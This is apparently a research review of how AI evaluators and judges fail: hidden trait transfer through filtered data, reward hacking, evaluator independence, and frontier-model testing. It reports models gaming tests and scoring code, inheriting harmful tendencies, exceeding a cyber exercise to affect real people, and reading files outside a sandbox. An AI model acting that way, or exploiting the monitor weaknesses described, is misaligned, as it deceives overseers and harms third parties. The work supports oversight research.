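Removing every training example that shows an unwanted trait can fail to stop the trait from spreading, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't purely numerical and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining outputs. This student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a copy without the owl instruction showed no comparable change. The researchers call this effect *subliminal learning*.

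More worrying traits also spread this way. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which is known to make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too. This teacher then produced lists of numbers, and the researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered lists gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, compared with less than 1% for students of harmless teachers.

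In a more realistic version, the same teacher wrote out its reasoning for school mathematics problems. The researchers removed every solution with a wrong answer, and a GPT-4.1 judge removed any that seemed harmful or misleading. Together these filters rejected 56% of the teacher's solutions. A student trained on the rest still gave harmful answers about 8% of the time, including some that recommended murder.

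Cloud and colleagues offer evidence that the judge didn't miss hints an outsider would have caught. This was a concern because the judge came from the same model family as the teacher. People who inspected the data found no hints either. More importantly, if the data had contained hints that any model could learn from, the trait should have passed to students built on a different base model, and it generally didn't. The one exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed traits to each other and reportedly started from the same weights.

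Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on some set of inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To see whether this is in the teacher's direction, take the inner product with $\Delta$:

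$$\Delta^{\top}\bigl(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\bigr) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2} \ge 0.$$

The result is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, at right angles to it. This holds whatever the inputs are about, including numbers. There is no such guarantee if the two models started with different weights. But the argument covers a single small step and real training takes many, so it doesn't predict how strongly a trait will be passed on.

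Later work found that how strongly traits pass to the student depends heavily on how it is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a student on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. When training could adjust all of the student's weights, the student named the cat as its favourite 3% of the time. When training could adjust only a very small add-on to the model, it did so 87% of the time. More data also strengthened the effect. Both kinds of training are common, so a developer can't assume that traits will pass on or that they won't.

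The evidence on transfer between different base models is mostly negative. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals transferred between Qwen and OLMo models, in both directions, and found no transfer. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between base models. They also discuss a related effect that crosses between models more easily, in which the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of listing numbers. Those answers seem to keep faint traces of the teacher's preference, which people and AI judges can often find by reading them.

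Subliminal learning is therefore mainly a risk within a model family. A judge that shares an agent's base model and is trained on the same outputs could in principle pick up the same trait. The experiments tested student models, not judges, so we don't yet know how much this would affect a judge's verdicts.

### Suppressing one shortcut can encourage another

A developer who has identified a shortcut can penalise it directly, but this can shift the problem elsewhere, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows. Reward models often favour long answers, so the researchers trained a small Llama model with a reward model and added a penalty for length. As they raised the penalty from zero to its highest level, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open trivia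 questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had left both about where they started, so the penalty caused the change.

A likely reason is that caveats take up words. Reward models also tend to favour confident answers, so dropping caveats shortens the answer and can earn extra reward. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only answer length and that test would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

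Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score on a fixed set of answers can rule this out. They constructed cases in which every such score, even one with access to the true reward, was identical, but the trained models ranged from better to worse. This is possible because a newly trained model writes different answers from those in the fixed set. A developer therefore has to test the new model's own answers and measure features other than the one the developer penalised. The researchers surveyed 30 published methods for removing such biases and found none that reported enough to show that the bias had gone rather than moved.

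*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained in environments based on regulations. After each loophole was closed, the models found others as training continued, and they learned to exploit the rules while "speaking in the dialect of compliance". If that kind of language sways a safety judge, closing loopholes one at a time could lead the judge to pass unsafe behaviour more often.

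### What can break the loop

These loops can be stopped. Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheating example before the imitation stage, then repeated the reinforcement learning with the same flawed reward. Cheating by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed near zero, although it would still have been rewarded. The model solved about 78% of the problems without cheating, more than under any other fix they tried. They could find the cheating examples because a program could check the arithmetic without relying on the editable test.

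Filtering is harder when the trait isn't visible. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) warned in *Subliminal Learning* that filtering might not be enough, even in principle. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) has since presented a method that identifies and prevents subliminal transfer in a Qwen model without harming its performance on the intended task. Most of the traits tested were preferences for particular animals, which may be easier to isolate than a tendency to deceive.

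Li, Sun and colleagues found that telling the judge about preference leakage did not help. The most effective fix they tried was to adjust the judge's scores using a separate set of examples. This reduced their measure of the judge's bias towards its students from 17.8 to 7.3, where zero means no bias.

Retiring a reward helps too, though the goblin case is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. The drop doesn't show that the model had lost its tendency to use them, because users could no longer choose the style that had produced two thirds of the goblin mentions. OpenAI's filter also depended on knowing which words to remove. A search for only "goblin" and "gremlin" would have left "raccoon" and "pigeon" in the data.

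Penalising one shortcut can reduce another rather than encourage it. In a separate test, Khalifa and colleagues left the cheating examples in and reduced the reward whenever the model cheated in the arithmetic game. A program can detect this cheating without knowing the right answer, by checking whether the model has altered the test or the problem. Cheating in the game fell below 20%. As the penalty increased, cheating also fell from 38% to 15% on the ordinary programming problems, where it took a different form and had no penalty.

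## What an independent evaluator would need, and how to test for it

An evaluator can lack independence in several ways at once. It may answer to the developer, run on the developer's model, or read a log that the developer could have edited. Anyone relying on a passing result needs to know which of these apply, and whether the evaluator catches what the system misses.

### Three grades, and the lowest of them

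Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading every audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on who controls the evaluator, which components it shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence.

| Grade | Who controls the evaluator | What it shares with the agent | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Model family and version, prompts, safety filters, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
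| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or provider, who controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the developer pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only by inventing a record before signing it |
| 3 | A body that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No learned component, and it reaches the data by its own route | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

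In the backup example, the agent's message "backup complete" is grade 0 evidence, and a server log that an administrator can edit is grade 1. The log reaches grade 2 if the agent's records are signed and an outside witness holds a fingerprint of them, so that later edits can be detected. At grade 3, the agent runs inside hardware that can prove which code produced each record. If a developer won't disclose which components it uses, the components grade can't exceed 1.

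A high evidence grade shows that nobody changed a record, but the record may still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that takes fingerprints of 3,413 public web addresses. It excluded 82 because its tool might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the tool had stopped at exactly its size limit. A genuine, signed fingerprint of half a page is no evidence about the other half. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the reading finished, what it covered and what it left out.

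The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weakness to exploit. A captured auditor can approve anything, an evaluator built on the agent's own model tends to miss what the agent missed, and an altered log can support any account of what happened. If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor runs the agent's own model on the agent's own account, the audit gets a grade of 0, whereas averaging would give it a 1.

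This argument depends on a 2 on one scale being equivalent to a 2 on another, which nothing guarantees because each scale only ranks arrangements. Splitting one level of the control scale into two would change some audits' grades even though the audits themselves stayed the same. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this criticism and ask auditors to publish all three grades along with the lowest.

### Detection figures that follow from assumptions

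Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often different audits would detect and report a fault that the agent had missed. They multiply the chance that the audit team catches the fault by the chance that the team then reports it. The components grade sets the first chance, using the common-cause model. The control grade sets the second, which they put at 60%, 90% and 100% for grades 1 to 3. The evidence must also contain a trace of the fault, since otherwise nobody can find it.

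For the components grades, the share of an evaluator's misses that have a cause in common with the agent is assumed to be 90%, 70%, 46% and 5%. An evaluator with a 10% miss rate then catches 9.9%, 29.0%, 50.9% and 85.9%, respectively, of the faults the agent missed. The 46% comes from Kohli's panel of nine judges, which graded sentences and not audits. The other three shares are chosen values.

The table shows the results for a prompt injection that makes the agent suppress a warning, and for an operator who rewrites the log afterwards.

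| Audit | Grades (control, components, evidence) | Lowest | Prompt injection | Rewritten log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, agent's model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, agent's model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 90.0% |
| Internal team, unrelated components, secure hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| Regulator's auditor, unrelated components, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 85.9% | 0% |
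| Suggested minimum for high-risk systems | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% | 90.0% |

All of these percentages are calculated from assumptions, not measured. The 5.9% is 60% of 9.9%, and it ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when the two assumed values behind it vary within limits that Ghanem and Al-Bander consider plausible. The zeros depend instead on the assumption that an edited log leaves no trace.

Ranking evaluators by their lowest grade can mislead here too. The internal team with unrelated components gets a 1, but its worst result is 51.6%, better than the 45.8% of an audit that gets a 2. That comparison also depends on an assumption about the fixed program, which grade 3 requires alongside judges from several vendors. If the program doesn't help with faults it wasn't written to find, the team's worst result falls to 30.6% and the audit does better. The model is a good reason to ask about all three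 kinds of independence, but it doesn't show which one a developer should pay for first.

### Changing the prompt or the model family

Control of an evaluator is a matter for contracts, and record-keeping establishes who could alter the evidence, but reducing the errors an evaluator shares with the agent takes technical changes. Some of these changes remove far more shared errors than others. From weakest to strongest, the main options are a new prompt, a new model family, a judge kept out of training, a reference check, and re-examination by people. The order is based on how much the evaluator still has in common with the agent, but an evaluator with less in common doesn't necessarily catch more faults.

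A new prompt can remove errors that come from the instructions, such as a missing criterion, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested this with agents that look up results and place orders in simulated patient records. She took 193 correct runs and made 416 copies with one fault each, such as a wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six openly available judges from three model families then assessed the faulty and correct versions separately. A judge's score was the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of their correct originals it flagged.

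Ghafouri gave the judges a general instruction, a request to check every step, or a clinical safety checklist. With the same evidence, the choice of instruction changed the average score by at most 0.10. Showing the judges what the records system had returned, as well as what the agent had asked it to do, raised the score by 0.39. Adding the agent's reasoning gave no overall benefit and lowered the score by 0.18 on faults where the agent had misreported a clinical value. A developer who can change only the judge's input should therefore start with the evidence. For weak judges, a new prompt may have almost no effect, as Im found when adding the policy to the GPT-4.1 judges' prompts.

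Using an evaluator from a different model family removes the habits specific to one developer's models and some of the self-preference. It doesn't remove faults that every model finds hard to detect, or habits that come from similarities in different developers' training data. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

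Adding more families helped little in Ghafouri's test, where the best judge scored 0.81 and all six together scored about 0.85. Combining judges can also bring one judge's weakness into the combined score. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had GPT, Claude and Gemini models grade 3,000 chatbot messages from mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. Claude marked 30.8% of the relevant messages as mishandling a crisis, but Gemini marked only 9.7%. Averaging the three scores would make the result more lenient on those messages, while requiring every judge to pass a message would keep the strictest judge's objection. A psychologist's ratings also suggested that Gemini was too lenient, but the study used only one psychologist, who had helped design the test.

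Adding a judge from a new model family also doesn't help if all the judges read the same bad data. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates panels of three reviewers that decide by majority vote. Without a shared fault, the panel failed on less than 2% of unsafe tasks. It failed on 99.6% when all three reviewers worked from the same faulty observation, and on 97.8% when they used the same faulty tool. The simulation uses assumed error rates for the reviewers, so it shows how a shared fault defeats a vote but not how often this happens in practice.

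### Keeping a judge out of the training loop

A *sealed judge* is an evaluator whose data, settings and schedule stay hidden from the process that improves the model, so the model can't learn to exploit that judge's particular errors. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested sealed judges on robots that improve through repeated rounds of training. In each round, the robot's control model trains on attempts that a judge rated well, and the new version replaces the old one if it scores higher.

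In one task, a simulated robot arm put objects in a basket, and a classifier trained within the loop decided which attempts had succeeded. In one round, the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures. The new version of the arm tended to fail while holding the object at the edge of the basket, which looks like success. The sealed judge was a program that checked the object's position in the simulation.

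The driving experiments exposed a different problem. The developer's judge scored new versions on scenes from the training loop, while the sealed judge scored them in Boston, a city the loop never used. In one set of runs, 8 of 15 new versions really improved on the loop's scenes but got worse in Boston. A judge that scored the loop's scenes without error would still have kept all eight. Huang and colleagues therefore divide a false gain into two parts. *Judge error* is the part of the reported gain that isn't real even on the loop's cases, and the *transfer gap* is the part that is real there but doesn't carry over to new ones.

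The old and new versions were run on the same hidden cases until a statistical test supported keeping or rejecting the new one, or the cases ran out. On 76 pairs of driving models with known results, the test accepted 11 of the 12 new versions that were better and none of the 59 that were worse. The chance of accepting a worse version is at most 5% per round, so a developer could expect up to one such mistake over 20 rounds.

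Both sealed judges had access to the true outcome, which a sealed language model wouldn't have. The study therefore supports hiding a reliable test from the training process, but it doesn't show that any hidden judge would be enough. In Zhou's experiments, judges that played no part in training still passed more wrong answers after training than before. Huang and colleagues found something similar when five ready-made judges assessed recordings from the basket task. In the round with the misleading failures, three of the five accepted more of those failures than the loop's own classifier had.

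A sealed judge also has to decide which versions are kept or released. In some of the driving runs, the sealed judge scored every version but the loop's own judge chose which to keep, and it kept three that were worse. The same could happen with a language model if a developer ran a sealed safety test but released the model based on its usual scores. Each attempt also needs new hidden cases, because retraining until the model passes the same ones makes them part of the reward target.

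### Reference checks and human readers

A reference check isn't learned, so it shares no learned habits with the agent. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a program compared research claims with the recorded evidence and found all 553 planted faults, with no false alarms on 19 controls. A language model with the same evidence found 61.8%, and one that could also use a calculator found 57.7%. The real gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because in 127 of its 211 misses the first model correctly rejected the claim but pointed to a different comparison from the one containing the planted fault. All the faults were variations on just two papers.

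A programmed check can still fail if its specification is wrong or if it reads the same faulty data as the agent. Ghafouri's results show how much a program's success depends on what its author thought to include. The benchmark she used has its own grader, and she wrote a second program that checks each step against the full patient record. The table shows the share of faults that each program and a majority of the six judges caught.

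| Planted fault | Benchmark's grader | Step checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong clinical code | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Misreported clinical value | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| All 416 faults | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The step checker and the judges tend to miss different faults, and Littlewood and Miller showed that such a pair can do better than independence predicts. Together they caught 97%, slightly more than the roughly 96% expected if their misses had been independent. By contrast, the misses of six judges from three families were far from independent. Because the combination raises a warning whenever either part does, it also includes the judges' false alarms.

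The remaining option is a person who checks the original record. That person shares no model, training data or software with the agent, and can notice a problem that nobody wrote into a specification. Ghafouri read 40 explanations that judges had given for passing runs with a misreported value. Any careful reader would have caught nine of these errors, because the judge had noted that the value contradicted the patient record and passed the run anyway.

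But human reviewers miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes two trials: 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a paper, and 522 reviewers found 2.6 of nine on average. A human audit and an AI audit of 340 statistical claims agreed 86% of the time, and a check of the disagreements found errors in both audits. Part of what people add is a different focus. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared comments on papers from *Nature* and related journals. Comments by two different AI models criticised the same thing for different reasons in 20.2% of pairs, compared with 14.4% for a person and a model and 8.1% for two people. So people seem to spread their attention more widely than models do.

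Human time is also limited, and false alarms use it up. Ghafouri estimates that if 1% of runs contained a fault, only a quarter of the warnings from her strongest judge would be real. If people review only the warnings, no one will see the false passes, so people also have to review some of the cases that passed.

### Counting the faults that both evaluators miss

All of these methods change what two evaluators share, but only a test can show whether the evaluators still miss the same faults. In the test, both evaluators assess the same cases with known faults, and the tester counts how many cases both miss.

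Suppose none of the $n$ cases gets past both evaluators. As with a clean run of ordinary tasks, setting the probability of that result, $(1-\beta)^n$, to 5% gives the sample size needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of joint false passes is below $\beta$:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\beta)}.$$

Showing that the rate of joint false passes is below 1% takes 299 cases with no joint false pass, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. If one joint false pass turns up, showing a rate below 1% takes 473 cases. That figure comes from the same exact binomial method that Chen used to find how often all models fail together.

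A tester should plan for more than the minimum number of cases. Even if the true rate is 0.5%, half the limit, there is a 78% chance of at least one joint false pass in 299 cases. The tester also has to choose the number of cases in advance or use a sequential test like the one for the robots. Adding cases until the result looks good would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

The tester can calculate the error correlation from the same data. With three or more evaluators, the tester should count the faults that all of them miss, because pairwise correlations don't determine that number.

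The test also needs correct runs, because an evaluator that rejects everything will never pass a faulty one. When Ghafouri's judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. They flagged about the same share of runs whose faults left the answer unchanged, so their flags did not distinguish those runs from correct ones.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Planting four errors in each of 75 documents gives 300 errors, but a reviewer who finds a glaring one may stop looking for the others in that document. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested for this effect in papers with four planted errors each. Reviewers were 4.9 points less likely to find an error next to a blatant one than next to a merely clear one, though the 95% interval ran from 11.8 points less likely to 1.2 points more likely. Because every paper had four errors, the test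 couldn't show whether having other errors present matters at all, so it is safer to plant only one error in each document.

A good overall result can also hide a high miss rate for one type of fault. Most of Ghafouri's judges caught all 18 dose errors, but 18 cases can only show that the miss rate for such errors is below about 15%. Showing a rate below 1% for each of her eight types of fault would take 299 cases of each, or 2,392 in total.

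### Why planted faults can mislead

Evaluators sometimes catch a planted fault by noticing a side effect of how it was planted. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of correct answers paired with deliberately wrong ones. The researchers had set a length limit to suit the judges' one-word verdicts, but it also applied to the models writing the answers, so every wrong answer that one of those models wrote in Turkish was cut off partway through. This made the judges appear to have a bias they didn't have, and distorted the measurement of a real one. In a safety test with the same flaw, an evaluator could get full marks just by noticing which answers were cut off.

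Even a well-made planted fault differs from one an agent arrives at by itself. Training an agent against a judge leaves the faults that look acceptable to the judge, and planted faults have not been through that filter. The kinds of fault may differ too. Ghafouri planted eight types, but her step checker flagged nine of the 587 ordinary runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted, all for the same type of fault. In those runs, the agents had rightly placed no order, but had not looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision. She leaves testing the judges on natural errors to future work.

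The 1% bound therefore applies to faults like the planted ones. To make the planted faults more like real ones, a tester can collect faults from real incidents and from the agent's own training runs, and have people or reference checks confirm them.

### How far a judge can stretch trusted labels

Instead of planting faults, developers can take a random sample of the agent's real work and have experts or a reference check label each case with its true score. These labels are expensive, so developers want to use a few of them to correct many AI verdicts. The usual method averages the AI judge's scores over many cases, then adds the average of the true score minus the judge's score on the labelled cases. The result is right on average, even if the judge is biased.

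Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many labels this can save. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and the truth. However many verdicts the judge gives, no unbiased method can reduce the number of labels by more than a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

They then prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge is right no more often than the model it grades. Such a judge can therefore at most halve the number of trusted labels needed for an estimate, for example from 1,000 to 500.

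This limit is especially severe for rare misbehaviour. Suppose an agent behaves well on 99% of tasks and its judge gives the right verdict on 99% of them. The judge could achieve that by passing everything, in which case $\rho$ is undefined and the verdicts save no labels. At best, it catches all the misbehaviour and wrongly flags an equal number of good runs, so $\rho^2$ is 0.495 and the saving is just under half. To cut the labels by more than a factor of ten, the judge would have to err on fewer than 0.2% of tasks, which is less than a fifth of the agent's rate of misbehaviour.

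In experiments on general-knowledge questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that the saving stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit assumes that judging is about as hard as the task, so a judge can save more where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Weak judges also need more labels before a correction becomes reliable. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula by which a judge that is right 60% of the time needs about ten times as many labels for the correction to reduce bias as one that is right 90% of the time.

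The result concerns the accuracy of a model's overall score. An imperfect judge can still help find individual faults, but a developer who wants to state how often an agent misbehaves can't replace most of the trusted labels with verdicts from a judge of similar ability.

### Skill against independence

A developer adding a second evaluator may have to choose between a skilled one that is related to the first and a less skilled one that is unrelated. Suppose the first evaluator wrongly passes 10% of unsafe systems. The table shows how many would get past both evaluators, calculated with the formula for two evaluators.

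| Second evaluator's false passes | Error correlation with the first | Unsafe systems that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 3.8% |
| 30% | 0 | 3.0% |
| 5% | 0.34 | 2.7% |
| 30% | 0.1 | 4.4% |

In the first two rows, the outside evaluator misses six times as many unsafe systems overall as the related one, but it catches more of those the first evaluator missed (70%, compared with 62%). An outside evaluator could miss up to 37% of all unsafe systems and still catch more of those than the related one, provided its errors are unrelated to the first evaluator's.

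That condition is hard to meet. If the outsider's correlation with the first evaluator is above about 0.06, the relative becomes the better choice, and differences in difficulty alone can produce more correlation than that. The relative is also the better choice if its own correlation is below about 0.38. The third row uses 0.34, the average between different families in the SynthAVE study, so a highly skilled evaluator from another family may do better than both.

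Song's experiment shows that giving up too much skill for independence can cancel the benefit. A small, inexpensive Gemini model reviewed work written by a Claude model, which comes from a different company, and did no better than Claude as a reviewer. The outsider with 30% false passes is more likely to be worth having if it is a different kind of evaluator, such as a program that tries to restore the backup but can run on only 70% of systems.

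The developer can settle the question by testing both candidates on the same planted faults. Reliably telling 3.0% from 3.8% would take several thousand faults, but the first evaluator will catch about nine tenths of them, so the developer only needs to test the candidates on the rest.

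## How frontier models are tested now, and what the rules ask of evaluators

Developers publish a system card, a long technical report, with each new frontier model. Anthropic names the models that carry out its alignment tests, so readers can see how closely those models are related to the one being tested. The judge for Claude Mythos 5.1, whose card came out in September 2026, was its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5.

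### One Claude model tests the next

Anthropic's main alignment test is an automated audit. An investigator model puts the new model into a simulated situation and tries to draw out bad behaviour. It can write the new model's instructions, play the user, make up tool results and restart the conversation. For Mythos 5.1, the investigators were Mythos 5 and a variant of it with less safety training. They ran about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions, mostly written by people. Mythos 5 then scored every transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour.

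This audit would be near the bottom for shared components on the scale that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose. Mythos 5 is also both investigator and judge, so if it overlooks some kind of misbehaviour, it may neither provoke that misbehaviour nor mark it down. The handwritten scenarios limit this problem because they add people's ideas of what might go wrong.

Unless Anthropic notes an exception, the audit's tests use none of the tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs from training, which makes it less likely that the model has learned the test. But this separation can't remove habits that the auditing model and the model it tests both learned, for example from training on Anthropic's constitution.

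Anthropic also checks whether its models grade a transcript more leniently when they believe Claude wrote it. Mythos 5.1 showed this bias slightly, the first model to do so since Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos 5, the judge in this audit, therefore seems to have passed the check, but Mythos 5.1 would be slightly biased if it judged the next model.

Anthropic considers the audit's scores useful mainly for comparing models, because how high or low the scores are depends on the choice of scenarios. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. A judge that is equally lenient towards all models in its own family can still rank them correctly, but a ranking doesn't show that harmful behaviour is rarer than a stated level. For very rare behaviour, even a perfect judge wouldn't be enough. If a model did something dangerous in one session in 10,000, there would be a 66% chance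 of seeing no example in 4,100 sessions. Anthropic accepts that no feasible number of sessions could measure such behaviour well.

Experts also read hundreds of transcripts. During training, a similar manual review showed that some tasks in which the model operates a computer rewarded destructive actions. Anthropic then audited all of these computer tasks and found that about half rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. It had tested new tasks for loopholes before using them, but the older models it used lacked the skill to find some of the loopholes, whether or not they also shared a blind spot with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has since found that weaker models discover more of the loopholes when given more computing time and better prompts.

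Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked it whether a draft of the alignment assessment was fair. The model's review found no material misrepresentation and called the draft "accurate and unusually candid". It also noted that the draft left out some known gaps in the audit and gave little detail on two observations by outside partners. Anthropic replied that it needed the partners' permission to describe those observations. The criticisms are more useful than the praise because Anthropic could check them against its records. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a similar review by Claude.

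### What outside testers found

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran alignment tests they had designed themselves on the other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

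Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a more serious problem, discovered in 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project, though the institute reported that no harm resulted.

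Another partner tested Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. In one of thousands of trials, the model read files outside the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The partner looked back and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rates the incident as minor because the model didn't hide what it did and changed nothing outside the test. But it acknowledges that external evaluators caught this and other recent incidents that its internal evaluations missed.

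In these cases, the outside testers found new behaviour by putting the models in different situations from those in Anthropic's audit. The audit uses simulated tools or isolated computers, so it couldn't have produced an attack over the live internet, and it includes few very long tasks or tasks with several agents. The cases don't show that a Claude judge read a transcript showing misbehaviour and passed it. If Anthropic had only replaced Mythos 5 with another company's judge, that judge would have read the same transcripts and missed the same behaviour.

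Outsiders had caught models exploiting tests before. NIST describes how, in early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw models alter tests or scoring code to raise their scores. Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online, and their scores fell by about 15% when it blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks. Inflated scores mislead anyone who relies on them, at any company.

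Outside scrutiny can also improve a developer's own search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by one outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic identified three of the cases after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. While preparing material for METR, it came across transcripts that the scan had missed, and these contained the fourth case.

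Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged in this first stage. The search found the four known cases again and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but even if they were independent, the result would only show, with 95% confidence, that the search misses fewer than 53% of such incidents. The evidence is weaker than that because all four came from one partner's tests. A break-in is easier to find than a subtle lie, though, because it leaves traces such as web addresses.

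### Who supplies the evidence

An outside evaluator may still depend on the developer for evidence. METR (2026) assessed how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research, rather than how it behaves. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

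For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again combined its own tests with information from Anthropic, and judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. METR later published a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic, based on much more of the company's internal information.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that internal measures didn't show AI doubling the pace of development on a sustained basis, and that external testing supported this. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's broader assessment put the acceleration of AI research at about 1.9 times, just below the doubling threshold, and possibly as high as three times.

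Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. On the biological tests, Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's decision but wants to know what result would have led to a different one. Without a stated threshold, readers can't tell how close a model came to failing, even if the evaluator is fully independent.

### The case for testing in-house

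Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. Anthropic tests unfinished versions throughout the later stages of training, reads training episodes and examines the model's internal activity. An outside team that sees a nearly finished model for ten days can't do most of this. Early testing also gives the developer time to fix a fault before release.

Security is another reason, since access to a powerful model without its safeguards is risky. Anthropic now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on, filters that can block a request or pass it to an older model. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, an older Claude model took over in 23% of Fable 5.1's attempts, and in about half of its coding attempts.

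In a separate coding test with Gray Swan's attack software, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. The result reflects what a user would experience, so it is useful for a decision about the product, but it is weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. Even with a random sample, this would only show that the rate of successful attacks is below about 0.8%, and the sample was not random because the classifier chose which requests reached the model.

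Outside testing also creates risks. The four break-ins happened in a partner's misconfigured tests, and the UK institute's test affected real people because the model could reach the internet. The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

Goldfarb and colleagues argue that a company can't credibly assess its own product, however good its methods, because the evaluator and the evaluated are the same entity. Several of them work for Forum AI, which builds independent evaluations, so they also have a stake in the question. They publish their standards but keep their test cases private so that developers can't train models to pass them, which helps keep the evaluation out of the reward target.

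Outsiders can also review a developer's documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the transparency and verifiability of cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, without testing the models. Reviewers can expose a weak argument this way, as the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case did, but they can't find a fault that doesn't show up in the documents.

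### Weak work that looked ordinary

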